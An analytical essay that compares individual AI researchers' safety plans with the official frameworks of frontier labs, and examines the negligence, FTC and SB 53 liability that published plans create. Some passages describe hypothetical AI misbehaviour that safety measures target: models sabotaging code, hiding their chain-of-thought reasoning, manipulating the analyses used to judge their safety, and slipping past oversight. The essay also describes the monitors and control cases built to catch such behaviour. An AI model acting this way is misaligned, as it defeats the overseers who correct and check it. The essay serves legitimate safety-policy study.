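# Why individual lab researchers can write more specific safety plans than their employers

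## What a safety plan is and who publishes one

A safety plan for advanced AI describes how to keep AI systems, including ones far more capable than today's, from causing a catastrophe. Frontier developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable models, publish official plans. Some of their researchers also publish plans under their own names, usually with a note that they do not speak for their employer. The researchers tend to be more specific, and they discuss questions that the official plans leave open, such as what a developer should do once AI systems carry out most AI research, or what happens if the methods for controlling those systems don't work.

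Several pressures might keep a company from writing as freely as its employee does. A published plan can expose the company to lawsuits and claims from investors, and it is hard to revise. Rivals and officials read it, and many people, who may disagree, have to approve it. How much these pressures explain depends first on what counts as a plan and on what kind of detail a company or a person can give.

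### Why anyone asks for a plan

One reason to ask AI developers how they plan to avoid a disaster is that they have warned of the danger themselves. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic wrote that the impact of AI might be comparable to that of the industrial and scientific revolutions, that no one yet knew how to train very powerful systems to be robustly helpful, honest and harmless, and that AI companies should put very serious effort into planning. *All the labs AI safety plans* (2025), which compares the policies of the three leading developers, opens by noting that their chief executives have agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

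At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish protocols for evaluating and reducing severe risks, and four more joined later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework that describes, among other things, how they set thresholds for catastrophic capabilities. The European Union's Code of Practice asks its signatories to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

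Rules of this kind extend a step or two beyond the present model. They do not explicitly require a strategy against existential risk (human extinction or something comparably final), which is one reason the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies on it separately. Seven outside reviewers gave Anthropic and OpenAI a D+, Google DeepMind a D and the other six companies an F. The reviewers are not neutral. Axios noted in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk and that several of the reviewers share its worries. The grades also rest largely on public material, plus a survey that four of the nine companies did not answer, so a company that kept an excellent plan private could score about as badly as one with no plan.

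### What a complete plan would contain

An end-to-end plan covers every stage from today's systems to an acceptable state after superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability in almost every field). Present systems need safeguards against misuse and theft. The next systems can do the work of AI researchers. Progress may then speed up sharply, and the developer has to decide how far to trust AI labour, including on safety research itself. Eventually, systems act in ways that people can no longer follow in any detail. *The Checklist* (2024), by Sam Bowman, who leads a safety research group at Anthropic, covers roughly these stages. For each stage, a planner has to explain how the developer will know it has begun, what must be ready by then, and what to do if it isn't.

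Moving from one stage to the next may be harder than the stages themselves. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic warns that once models automate research, they may also produce much of the analysis people use to judge the models' safety, and may be able to manipulate it. A plan for that point needs more than "test the model thoroughly", because the tests are also in doubt.

One reader's comment on *The Checklist* gives an example of an end state. The reader proposed an "exit plan" in which developers aim for AI systems that people can trust at least as much as well-regarded humans, in both judgement and alignment (whether a system pursues the goals its developers intended). The reader wanted developers to reach this point more than three years before competition would force anyone to build substantially superhuman systems. Three years may be too few or more than anyone will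 get, but others can dispute that figure, whereas "AI that benefits humanity" is too vague to dispute.

### What companies publish

An official plan is a document that a company publishes in its own name about future safety measures. Companies publish several kinds, each with a narrower purpose than an end-to-end plan.

A **statement of views** gives a company's general outlook. In *Core views on AI safety*, Anthropic describes three scenarios. In the optimistic one, existing techniques are already mostly enough. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is a real possibility, but enough scientific work can avert it. In the pessimistic one, nobody can control a system that is broadly more intelligent than its makers. Anthropic describes its own role in each scenario. In the pessimistic one, it would collect evidence that the problem has no solution and sound the alarm. The document doesn't give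 the scenarios probabilities or name a specific test that would settle which one is true.

A **safety framework** sets out which safeguards a model must have if tests show it has dangerous capabilities. METR counted twelve companies with one in December 2025. Nine of the frameworks included conditions for halting deployment, and eight included conditions for halting development. These documents contain most of the if-then detail that companies publish, and some of it is precise. For instance, Anthropic will count AI research as automated if its models could replace its entire research and engineering staff at a cost within a factor of five, or if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons likely related to automation. The frameworks tend to be less detailed about more dangerous systems. *All the labs AI safety plans* records that in 2025 Anthropic had not yet defined the safeguards one level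 above those its best model required, and that Google DeepMind wrote only that it "might" put a model on hold if safeguards fell short. Since version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic has organised its recommendations around "a strong argument" for safety, because it says it cannot yet give highly specific detail in advance.

A **technical agenda** is a programme of research. Google DeepMind's safety team published a long agenda, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, in April 2025. It defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as systems at roughly the level of the top one per cent of skilled adults. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Existential Safety Strategy* (2025), a table of what each company had published, summarises the agenda. The team distinguishes misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, and works on the first two. It proposes two defences against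 misalignment, one in the model's training and one in the security of the system around it. Decisions to deploy would rest on a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the model either lacks a dangerous capability or could not misbehave without being caught. An agenda like this can describe methods in great detail without specifying what the company will do if the research fails.

A **risk report** is mostly about models that already exist. Anthropic has committed to publishing one every three to six months that covers each model's capabilities, the safeguards in place, the remaining risk, and whether the benefits justify that risk. Staff experts draft the report, and the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer approve it. The report also includes some planning. It must outline how the company will keep monitoring and reducing the risks, and Anthropic commits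 to either following the safeguards as described or reporting noteworthy departures.

A **roadmap** is a list of goals. Anthropic's covers security, alignment, safeguards and policy. The company calls these "not hard commitments but rather public goals" and says it will grade itself on them openly. Anthropic (2026) reported in April that it had met two of them. One was to launch a set of "moonshot" research projects, and the company replaced that goal with more detailed ones for the projects themselves. Roadmaps and risk reports make a company easier to monitor, but GovAI, an AI governance research institute, cautions in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that both still rely largely on what the company reports about itself.

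### What employees publish

A personal plan is a document about future safety measures that a current employee publishes in their own name, with a disclaimer that it does not represent the employer's position. The disclaimer usually includes statements that the company has not promised anything in the plan and that colleagues may disagree with it. Bowman, for example, writes that nothing in his text is a firm commitment on Anthropic's behalf and that most people there would dispute at least a few major points.

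Personal and official plans are not always easy to tell apart. A later piece by Bowman, *Putting up Bumpers* (2025), appeared on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, which the company runs. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publishes essays on his own website. The Future of Life Institute listed work by both men in its table as evidence of the company's planning. That is understandable, especially for a chief executive, but it can credit a company with details it has not adopted. In one essay, Amodei aims for tools by 2027 that can "reliably detect most model problems" by examining a model's inner workings, but it is far from obvious whether this sets a deadline for Anthropic.

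### Content and commitment

A safety plan can be specific in its content or in its commitments. Specific content is detail about triggers, actions, dates, probabilities, fallbacks and an end state. Specific commitment is detail about what a named party has promised to do and can be held to.

A company might, for example, publish this sentence: "If a model fails test X, training stops within 24 hours." The company owns or rents the computers and employs the people who run them, so the sentence is a promise about its own conduct. If training is still running two days after the failed test, anyone who finds out can say the company broke its promise.

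Now suppose a researcher at the same company publishes the same sentence in a blog post. The researcher cannot stop the run, so the sentence can only be a recommendation or a forecast. If training goes on, the recommendation was ignored or the forecast was wrong, but nobody has broken a promise. The closest the researcher can come to a commitment is a sentence about their own conduct, such as "if a model fails test X and training goes on, I will resign".

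An individual can make a plan as specific as they like, but can promise only what they will do themselves. A company can offer specific content, commitments, or both. The goals in Anthropic's roadmap are fairly specific but weak as commitments. By contrast, in 2025 Anthropic described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep risks below "acceptable levels". That is a serious promise, but it leaves its most important term open. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reads the current policy mainly as an account of what the company worries about and plans to do. He concludes that because Anthropic can change the text at any time, it is mostly asking readers to trust it.

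Counting the details in a researcher's post and an employer's framework compares forecasts with promises. It is fairer to compare the content alone, and then ask separately what the company would have risked by committing to each detail.

Six points serve for comparing content. Here they are with the invented sentence as a trial case.

| Point | What a reader should be able to find | In the invented sentence |
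|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The observation that sets the measure in motion | A failed test X, though without the score that counts as failure |
| Action | What happens then | Training stops |
| Responsible party | Who makes the decision and who carries it out | Missing |
| Date | By when | Within 24 hours |
| Fallback | What to do if the action fails or proves impossible | Missing |
| End state | The condition under which the measure, or the whole plan, has done its work | Missing: no word on when training may resume |

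The table has no row for probabilities because a writer can attach one to any of the six rows. Missing rows are fairly common in real documents. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development if other well-resourced developers did the same. The Future of Life Institute objected that these proposals don't define what would trigger a pause, what would lift it or who would adjudicate. In the table's terms, they lack a trigger, an end state and a responsible party. The checklist measures only whether the details are present, so a plan that fills all six rows can still be bad.

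### A strong and a weak form of the thesis

The thesis that incentives make official plans vaguer than personal ones has a strong and a weak form. In the strong form, incentives explain all of the gap. The company has a plan about as specific as those its researchers publish, but lawyers, investors, rivals and internal disagreement keep it from publishing that plan. In the weak form, incentives explain part of the gap, and the company may also lack a plan.

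Gradings of public documents are not enough to decide between the two, because a company with a private plan would look the same from outside as a company with none. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute found no explicit strategy for keeping AGI aligned or under control at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and no public plan with quantitative bounds on the risk of failure at any of the eight companies it examined. David Krueger of the University of Montreal, a reviewer for the 2026 index, takes the absence at face value, perhaps rightly, and in the institute's summary of the results he calls the companies' lack of progress towards credible plans scandalous. The one admission on record is from Z.ai, a Chinese developer, which told the institute that it did not yet have an explicit strategy for existential risk and was working on one. This favours the weak form, but only for one company,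 which is not among the three leaders.

Labs may also publish less specific plans because they don't know what they will need to do. In 2023 Anthropic endorsed the saying that "planning is indispensable, but plans are useless", since safety methods are hard to work out before the systems exist. This is a good reason, but it can't explain the gap alone, because a researcher at the same lab has much the same evidence and writes down a best guess anyway. A wrong guess has different consequences for the lab than for the researcher. If those consequences explain the whole gap, detailed plans should turn up wherever the consequences are mild, such as in confidential papers, files that a court forces into the open, and the accounts of people who have left. If they explain only part of it, some of those sources should have few detailed plans too.

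## How personal and official plans compare on the page

The gap between personal and official plans needs explaining only if a side-by-side comparison shows that it exists. Sam Bowman's *The Checklist*, published in September 2024, is a good personal plan to use. It is now partly out of date, because in October 2024 Anthropic replaced the framework he relied on, and it has rewritten the framework again since. But his plan and the framework he used come from the same company at about the same time, so they make a fairer comparison than most pairs.

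### What *The Checklist* asks for

Bowman gives his best guess at the major goals that Anthropic, or a developer in a similar position, must reach for the arrival of broadly superhuman AI to go well. He says that Anthropic has not committed to any of it, and that he is sharing, with permission, a snapshot of many leadership discussions, Google documents and lunch-table conversations at the company about longer-term safety strategy. People at Anthropic were evidently discussing more than the company published. This gives some support to the strong form of the thesis, though the conversations were far from an agreed plan.

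Bowman's central term is transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that could replace people in any job they can do remotely, including AI research. If TAI is possible, he expects it this decade, and substantially superhuman systems might follow within months or years. He divides the future into three chapters based on what Anthropic's strongest models can do, and ties the chapters to the company's AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which require stronger protections for more dangerous models.

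Chapter 1 covers the time before TAI and has 19 goals. The first is to stay close to the frontier, because a developer that falls behind loses most of its chance to contribute. Bowman calls this "perhaps our top priority" within the limits that safety sets. Alignment has to work well by early TAI, but it needn't be perfect, because people won't yet trust AI systems with the highest-stakes decisions and would probably catch misbehaviour before it became a catastrophe. In case the training falls short, he wants safeguards that would hold even if the model were trying to do serious harm. Researchers would test these by building small, deliberately misaligned systems and seeing whether they could get past the oversight.

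Many of the other goals in this chapter concern evidence. Bowman wants Anthropic to keep a few detailed draft safety cases, update them often, and choose research projects by how likely they are to contribute to one. He thinks it should have strong tests for each safety level ready one level early, since a good test takes many attempts. Trusted outside organisations should eventually judge the safety cases. Anthropic can't do much to create these organisations without a conflict of interest, and Bowman calls the need for them the most urgent safety problem that the company cannot directly address. He also wants the company to prepare for a pause, because he thinks preparation might determine whether it survives the damage to its finances and morale.

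Chapter 2, in which TAI has begun to arrive, has six goals. A model's weights, the numbers that training produces and a thief would need to copy, will be among the most sought-after resources in history. Protecting them from the most capable states may require air gaps (physically separating computers from outside networks), though this would make most researchers' work much harder. Tests have to be fast and largely automatic because every nontrivial advance may change the risks. By the end of the chapter, Anthropic must have solved the core problems of alignment "fully, perfectly", or a related problem such as corrigibility (roughly, an AI system's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off). Bowman expects AI researchers to do much of this work. He also makes the welfare of AI systems a major priority and wants Anthropic to offer tools that help people and institutions make high-stakes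 decisions.

Chapter 3 has no goals, "because we hope not to have any". By this stage, models are broadly superhuman, governments are heavily involved, and a developer that has not solved the big safety problems is unlikely to recover from a major error. If Anthropic still has major decisions to make, it should try to hand them to institutions with the democratic legitimacy and wisdom to make them well, though some of those institutions may not exist yet.

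The number of goals falls from 19 to six to zero as the systems become more dangerous. Official frameworks also become less detailed at the more dangerous stages, so writing in his own name did not help Bowman say much about the hardest one. He leaves it blank partly on purpose, because he expects automated systems to handle any remaining research better than people could.

### The missing exit plan

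Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, proposed the "exit plan" in reply to Bowman. He had to infer the end state himself. As far as he could tell, Anthropic would solve alignment perfectly and then hand things over to the government. He wanted Bowman to describe the end state clearly and argue that it was acceptable, so that readers could also judge whether the earlier steps were likely to lead there.

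Greenblatt doubted both halves of the plan he had pieced together. Bowman had listed no concrete research bets that might solve alignment perfectly, and Greenblatt suspected that few exist and that all of them would probably fail. The other half left the decision to the government, but officials who need a plan will probably ask the people who are writing plans now, so the question may just return to the plan's author. Greenblatt also worried that, without a more definite proposal, the default would be to build wildly superhuman AI as fast as possible. He would rather ensure a delay of perhaps five years or more after full TAI.

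Greenblatt's other main objection was that Bowman would strengthen security one level too late. Bowman would defend the weights against all but the most sophisticated state attackers at ASL-4, and add protection against those attackers at ASL-5. Greenblatt thought a developer needs the stronger protection once its models make AI research more than five times as productive, which he expected to happen before models became broadly superhuman. Readers can only make an objection like this if the plan specifies when each protection will be in place.

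Greenblatt, who did not work for an AI developer, put more numbers in a comment than Bowman put in most of his chapters. Bowman's job may still have constrained him, or Greenblatt may like numbers more. But incentives may not be the main reason for the most important gap, the lack of a method for perfectly aligning a superhuman system. If hardly any plausible methods exist, Anthropic can't be keeping a good one out of its official plan for fear of lawyers or rivals.

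### *The Checklist* beside Anthropic's framework

When Bowman wrote, version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was in force. It focused on catastrophic risks, which Anthropic defined as large-scale devastation (such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage) that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. *Responsible Capability Scaling* summarises the company's most notable commitment, which was to pause scaling its models, delay deploying them, or both, whenever its ability to scale exceeded its ability to follow the safety procedures for the relevant level. The right-hand column below combines that summary with Bowman's description of how the policy worked.

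| Point | *The Checklist* | Responsible Scaling Policy 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Partly. A chapter begins when models reach a certain capability, but Bowman expects the start of Chapter 2 to be gradual and ambiguous. | Present for near-term models. Tests show which safety level a model needs, though good tests for the higher levels were still on Bowman's list of things to build. |
| Action | Present. There are 25 goals, many with research methods attached. | Present. Anthropic applies the safety procedures for the model's level. |
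| Responsible party | Present. Safety teams do the work, two further teams check it, and the board has the final say. | Present. Anthropic makes the promise, and Bowman describes the board as approving major deployments. |
| Date | Partly. Goals fall due at capability levels. Tests for ASL-5, for example, should be ready when models reach ASL-4. | Partly. Safeguards fall due before scaling or deployment goes on, whenever that is. |
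| Fallback | Partly. External safeguards back up alignment training, and the company prepares to pause. Chapter 3 has no fallback. | Present. If Anthropic can't follow the procedures, it pauses scaling or delays deployment. |
| End state | Partly. Legitimate institutions take over the largest decisions, with no test of whether they are ready. | Partly. A pause can end once Anthropic can follow the procedures, but that settles the matter for one model only. |

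The framework scores slightly higher than *The Checklist*. Another scorer might change a cell or two, but only a generous one would give *The Checklist* a clear win. *The Checklist* seems more specific because it covers more topics. Bowman discusses the theft of research ideas that departing staff carry in their heads, the welfare of AI systems, and how a pause would affect Anthropic's finances. He also continues into the period of superhuman AI, though not very far. The six points assess how fully a plan specifies its measures, so a narrow plan can score well.

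A framework also has to work when the people applying it don't share its purpose. Bowman proposes the LeCun Test, named after the AI researcher Yann LeCun, in which another developer adopts a copy of Anthropic's policy and puts someone in charge of it who thinks worries about AGI are mostly nonsense. If Anthropic has written the policy well, that developer should still behave safely, or at least fail where everyone can see it. *The Checklist* would not pass, because a hostile colleague could simply declare that a goal such as "largely solving" alignment had been met. It doesn't have to pass, because nobody has to carry it out, and such a goal is still useful to a sympathetic colleague.

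Bowman writes that a vague official policy earns little trust, but one that is too detailed too early may commit the company to costly busywork on the wrong problems.

Anthropic has since moved away from the structure he used. Version 2.0 took effect on 15 October 2024, and version 3.1, from April 2026, puts the notes on ASLs in an appendix. The Future of Life Institute records a larger change in version 3.0, in which Anthropic gave up its promise to pause regardless of what competitors do. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic discussed this change in a post of his own. The current policy would therefore get a lower score for its fallback than the table shows. *The Checklist* still includes preparing for a pause that the company no longer promises in the same form.

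### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

The closest thing to a personal plan in the institute's file on Google DeepMind is a pair of posts from December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* and *How Can Interpretability Researchers Help AGI Go Well?*, by the team that studies the internal workings of neural networks. According to the institute's summary, the team had given up on ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer whole networks and would now choose work by whether it helps AGI go well. It would rely more on proxy tasks, measurable stand-ins for the real problem, to check its progress. One reason for the change was that partial understanding had already proved useful, for instance in uncovering a model's hidden goals or knowledge.

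That is a strategy for one research team. According to the institute, it has an action and a responsible party but no trigger for the company as a whole, no fallback and no end state. DeepMind's official Frontier Safety Framework is more specific about triggers. Version 3.1, from April 2026, has one threshold for models whose ability to do machine-learning research signals a risk of severe harm. A lower threshold, for stealth and situational awareness (a model's grasp of its own circumstances), serves as an early warning. The framework's commitments about how DeepMind will respond have weakened, however. In the first version, DeepMind wrote that it "would put on hold" further deployment or development in certain cases. In the second, its response "may involve" a hold, and the institute found no such commitment in versions 3.0 and 3.1.

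DeepMind's research agenda, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, is stronger evidence against the thesis because it is detailed and has the company's name on it. The team proposes to counter misuse by looking for dangerous capabilities before anyone exploits them, then securing the model, restricting access, monitoring its use and training it to be safer.

The institute's summary names the report's two kinds of safety case, inability cases and control cases. Suppose DeepMind wants to release a model that might sabotage the code it writes. If testing shows that the model can't write convincing sabotage, an inability case may be enough. Once a more capable successor can, DeepMind will need a control case, with good evidence that its monitors detect sabotage. The report thus gives a way to reason about safety as models become more capable, which is a good part of what an end-to-end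 plan needs.

DeepMind let the report appear as a company document, although it may be the work of researchers who share an employer, and DeepMind's leaders may never have adopted it as their strategy. Whatever keeps companies from writing specific plans evidently does not stop them from publishing detailed methods. Companies are vaguer about what they will do if those methods fail.

OpenAI's official documents follow a similar pattern. *How we think about safety and alignment* sets out five principles, including embracing uncertainty and keeping humans in control, and explains how each affects the company's work. The Preparedness Framework of April 2025 is more exact, with a trigger, an action and a condition for starting again. If a model reaches the "Critical" threshold, OpenAI will halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet the matching standard. The institute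 also points out that OpenAI can get around this commitment, since it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and its leadership can override the internal Safety Advisory Group.

The institute's entry on OpenAI's strategy contains no plan by an individual researcher to compare with these documents. OpenAI's staff may have written such plans that the institute didn't gather, so OpenAI isn't evidence for or against a gap between personal and official plans. The company has at least begun to write about end states. In *AI #197*, Zvi Mowshowitz praises an OpenAI post on not giving the future over to AI, though he complains about the wider discussion, saying that "handover is not the plan" is not itself a plan.

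### What the Future of Life Institute looked for

The institute's existential-safety indicator is the broadest check on whether companies have published strategies. The institute wants a technical agenda that is highly likely to solve alignment and control, clear criteria for halting, and a roadmap for defending against cyberattacks by states. A company should also explain how it or society would govern a superintelligence, how it would stop insiders from using one to seize power, and how it would share the benefits if AI replaced human workers. Bowman's plan would also fall well short of these standards.

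In July 2026, the institute reported these findings:

| Company | Existential-safety strategy |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | No explicit strategy for ensuring control or alignment of AGI, but regular updates to research and planning |
| Meta | No strategy, but the company has begun to engage and has added loss of control to its framework |
| xAI | No strategy, and no evidence of progress after some early efforts |
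| Z.ai | No explicit public strategy, but the company reports an internal one |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Mistral | No public strategy |

As in 2025, the institute found no public plan with quantitative bounds at any company.

Z.ai, which had no explicit strategy in the late 2025 edition, has now told the institute that it has an internal strategy but not a public one. This is the most direct evidence so far for the strong form of the thesis, since a company claims to have a plan that outsiders can't read. However, it is only one company's claim, and Z.ai also pointed to the many uncertainties about possible solutions, so its internal strategy may not be very specific either.

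For these findings, the institute's staff collected public material up to 3 June 2026, including policies, research papers, blog posts and interviews with company leaders. They preferred the companies' own documents to press reports, and in April they sent out a 35-question survey. Reviewers then graded the evidence and set their own weights for the indicators within each domain. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies report.

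The grades are a poor guide to how specific a plan is, because the grade for existential safety also covers internal monitoring, technical research and support for outside researchers. According to the institute, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind scored above the rest only because of their research and their support for outside researchers.

The institute counted the posts by DeepMind's interpretability team as company evidence, along with Bowman's and Amodei's writing. This makes the result more telling in one way, because the institute found no explicit strategy at any of the three leading companies even with the employees' writing included. But neither edition's entry for Anthropic mentions *The Checklist*, which comes closer to an end-to-end plan than several of the documents the institute does list. The institute also leaves out documents that mainly give recommendations to others, such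 as governments, so the reviewers may not have seen some of the companies' thinking about the later stages.

### Where official documents are more exact

Companies are often most precise about safeguards they already use. OpenAI, for example, has described how it monitors its internal coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run software for its staff. According to the institute's summary, a frontier-class reasoning model reviews the full history of each conversation, including the agent's chains of thought (the reasoning it writes out as it works). The model alerts the company to actions that may go against the user's intentions or break internal rules, and it covers all of OpenAI's standard internal coding deployments. Someone planning safety measures in a blog post might write only "monitor the agents closely", without these details.

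OpenAI has also been specific about a mistake. It wants to avoid rewarding or punishing models for what they write in their chains of thought, since that could teach them to hide their reasoning, but it found that it had accidentally done this to a limited extent while training some released models. It disclosed the problem, fixed the affected parts of the reward process, and reported no clear evidence that the models had become harder to monitor.

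Anthropic's current policy has a similarly precise rule about outside review. At least one external reviewer must examine a risk report if it covers models past the company's threshold for automated AI research and Anthropic has significantly redacted it. A redaction is significant if it removes information that a reasonable outside safety researcher would consider important for judging the overall risk. The policy also lists who can make that judgement: the Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Few personal plans are likely to be that detailed.

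An employee would struggle to match this sort of detail, because the facts belong to the company and a researcher on one team may not know how another team's monitoring works or have permission to describe it. Individual researchers are at much less of a disadvantage when writing about superhuman systems, since nobody has inside information about them. Even without pressure from lawyers or investors, this could explain some of the observed pattern, in which companies write precisely about what they run today and individuals write more freely about what might come later.

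Company plans are sometimes less specific because the company has worked out a measure but hasn't promised to adopt it. Anthropic intends to log all its critical AI development activity and have AI systems search the logs for security threats and worrying behaviour by people or models. It includes stricter controls, such as enforcing internal usage rules against everyone up to the chief executive, only in its recommendations for the industry as a whole, and does not promise to adopt them alone.

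### Who writes personal plans

Few employees write a plan like Bowman's, and this distorts any comparison between personal and official plans. Suppose a company employs two hundred safety researchers and three of them publish plans, one of which is excellent. People will link to the excellent one for years and overlook the other two plans and the 197 researchers who wrote none. Anyone who compares that plan with the company's framework is then comparing the best of two hundred possible authors with a document the company had to produce. An employee with nothing specific to say doesn't have to publish a plan, but a company that has signed the Seoul commitments or falls under California's law has to publish one regardless.

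Bowman was also unusually well placed to write a plan. He led a research group with a long-term mandate, spent much of his time on these questions and could draw on colleagues across the company. Another user reposted his piece, with his permission, on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers. A duller plan would have been less likely to be reposted or to draw a long reply from Greenblatt.

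Selection can also make personal plans look less specific than they are. Bowman had permission to share what he wrote. If other researchers were refused permission or decided not to ask for it, their plans are missing from the comparison, and some may have been more specific than his. It is hard to say which effect is larger. A fairer test would be to collect every plan that current employees of the three leading companies published in a given year, including the forgettable ones, and score them against the frameworks in force that year.

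## How a published plan creates legal liability

Suppose an AI company publishes the sentence from the earlier example, "If a model fails test X, training stops within 24 hours." A model fails the test on Monday, and on Thursday the company is still training it. The company has broken its promise, but breaking a promise to the public isn't always unlawful. Whether the company is liable depends on where the sentence appeared, who relied on it and whether anyone was harmed. An injured person might sue for negligence, a consumer-protection agency might call the sentence deceptive, and some states now penalise a developer for departing from its own safety framework. Investors may also have claims under securities law, which has different rules.

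### Negligence

A person who sues a company for negligence must usually show that it owed them a duty of care, that it took less care than a reasonable company would have, and that this caused their loss. Training until Thursday is therefore not negligence by itself. But suppose a criminal uses the finished model three months later to shut down a hospital's computers, and the hospital sues.

The hospital's lawyers would show the court the sentence from the plan. US courts generally accept a company's own safety rules as evidence of what reasonable care required, but they don't treat breaking those rules as automatically negligent. A company's rules may be stricter than the law, and punishing it for that would give other companies a reason to write no rules at all. The company could argue that the 24-hour limit was extra caution, or that test X turned out to be a poor test. The hospital would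 reply that the people who knew the model best had decided in advance to stop at this point. A jury might well find that persuasive.

Causation would be harder to prove. The sentence doesn't specify when training could resume, so the court couldn't use it to determine how long a pause would have lasted. If the company had paused on Tuesday, repaired a fault and resumed on Friday, the hospital would probably have suffered the same attack. A plan with conditions for resuming would make it easier to show what a pause would have changed, which gives the company a reason to leave those conditions out.

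A company may also be liable if it has no safety plan. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) cite a 1932 case about a tugboat with no working radio receiver. Most tugs had none, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care, because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo at stake. The test was reasonable practice, which can be stricter than common practice. Kierans and colleagues apply this test to guidance on generative AI from NIST, the US standards institute, which suggests that developers have a plan to halt any system that poses unacceptable risk. They conclude that a company without such a plan would be liable for any damage that follows, and that many AI companies already seem to be in breach.

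That conclusion is too strong. The NIST framework is voluntary, and developers may apply it according to their needs and resources. A plaintiff would still have to prove that the missing plan caused the loss. Kierans and colleagues work mainly in computing and philosophy, and their main precedent is only distantly related to AI. Their more modest claim, that a court may treat voluntary standards as evidence of reasonable care, is much easier to accept, particularly when companies have publicly endorsed those standards.

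On that more modest view, a company should have some plan to halt development, but it needn't be precise. "We have a process for halting development when risks are unacceptable" would follow NIST's suggestion about as well as the 24-hour sentence, but would be much less useful to the hospital.

### Deceptive-practice law

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce". Under the Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) 1983 policy, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that anyone lost money.

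The 24-hour sentence reads like a description of how the company operates. If it is still on the company's website on Thursday, the FTC could argue that the company is now telling customers something false. The company might answer that its safety framework is for policymakers and researchers, and that nobody chooses a chatbot because of test X. That may be true of someone who wants a recipe, but a bank or a hospital choosing a supplier might care a lot. The FTC also presumes that express claims are material, so the company would have to show that this one wasn't.

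Vague language is legally much safer. "We are deeply committed to safety" is hard to disprove, and courts tend to treat such phrases as promotional talk that no reasonable buyer relies on.

The clearest precedents concern privacy. The FTC charged Facebook with telling users that they could keep information private and then repeatedly allowing others to see it. The resulting order, final in 2012, included no fine, but in 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion over charges that it had violated the order. A first case under section 5 often ends with an order that makes later breaches expensive. Only the FTC can enforce section 5, but many states have similar laws, and some let customers sue. In California, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property because of the practice, which would rule out most people who had merely read a safety framework and believed it.

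### Laws that make developers follow their own frameworks

California can enforce SB 53 without showing that anyone was harmed or misled. *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a summary by the law firm Goodwin, describes SB 53 as the first law of its kind in the United States and gives its effective date as 1 January 2026. The law's main duties apply to large frontier developers, which have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and, with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

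The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires such a developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework describing how it approaches ten topics. These include thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of unreleased model weights and the risks of using its models internally. The act doesn't set the thresholds or require a pause at any point, and the company decides how much to promise on each topic.

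If this framework includes the 24-hour sentence, the company is in violation by Tuesday morning. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. The act doesn't say whether each further day of training would be a new violation.

The act also bars frontier developers from making any "materially false or misleading statement" about the catastrophic risks their models pose or how they manage those risks. A large developer also may not make such a statement about whether it is following its framework. The act makes an exception for "a statement that was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, amendments to the bill added this exception and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

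If the company's leaders honestly intended to stop within 24 hours when they published the sentence, and had good reason to think they could, the exception would protect the original statement. It probably wouldn't protect a spokesperson who knows about the failed test and says on Wednesday that the company is following its framework. The exception covers only statements, so it doesn't excuse the failure to stop. If engineers find on Monday afternoon that test X was faulty and reasonably decide to continue training, they have still departed from the published sentence, which makes no allowance for faulty tests. The attorney general might ask for very little or not sue at all, but the company would have to rely on that leniency.

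The company could have changed the sentence in advance. SB 53 requires a large developer to review its framework every year and to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. This makes revision legally easy, though it may have other drawbacks for the company.

The hospital could still claim negligence, since SB 53 leaves remedies under other laws in place, and SB 53 might even strengthen the claim. In California, breaking a law can create a presumption of negligence if the law exists to prevent the kind of harm that occurred to the kind of person who suffered it. The hospital could argue that SB 53 is such a law, and that the company broke it by departing from its own framework. Whether a court would agree is uncertain, partly because the legislature allowed only the attorney general to enforce the penalties. If it did agree, the company's own sentence would carry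 far more weight than in an ordinary negligence case.

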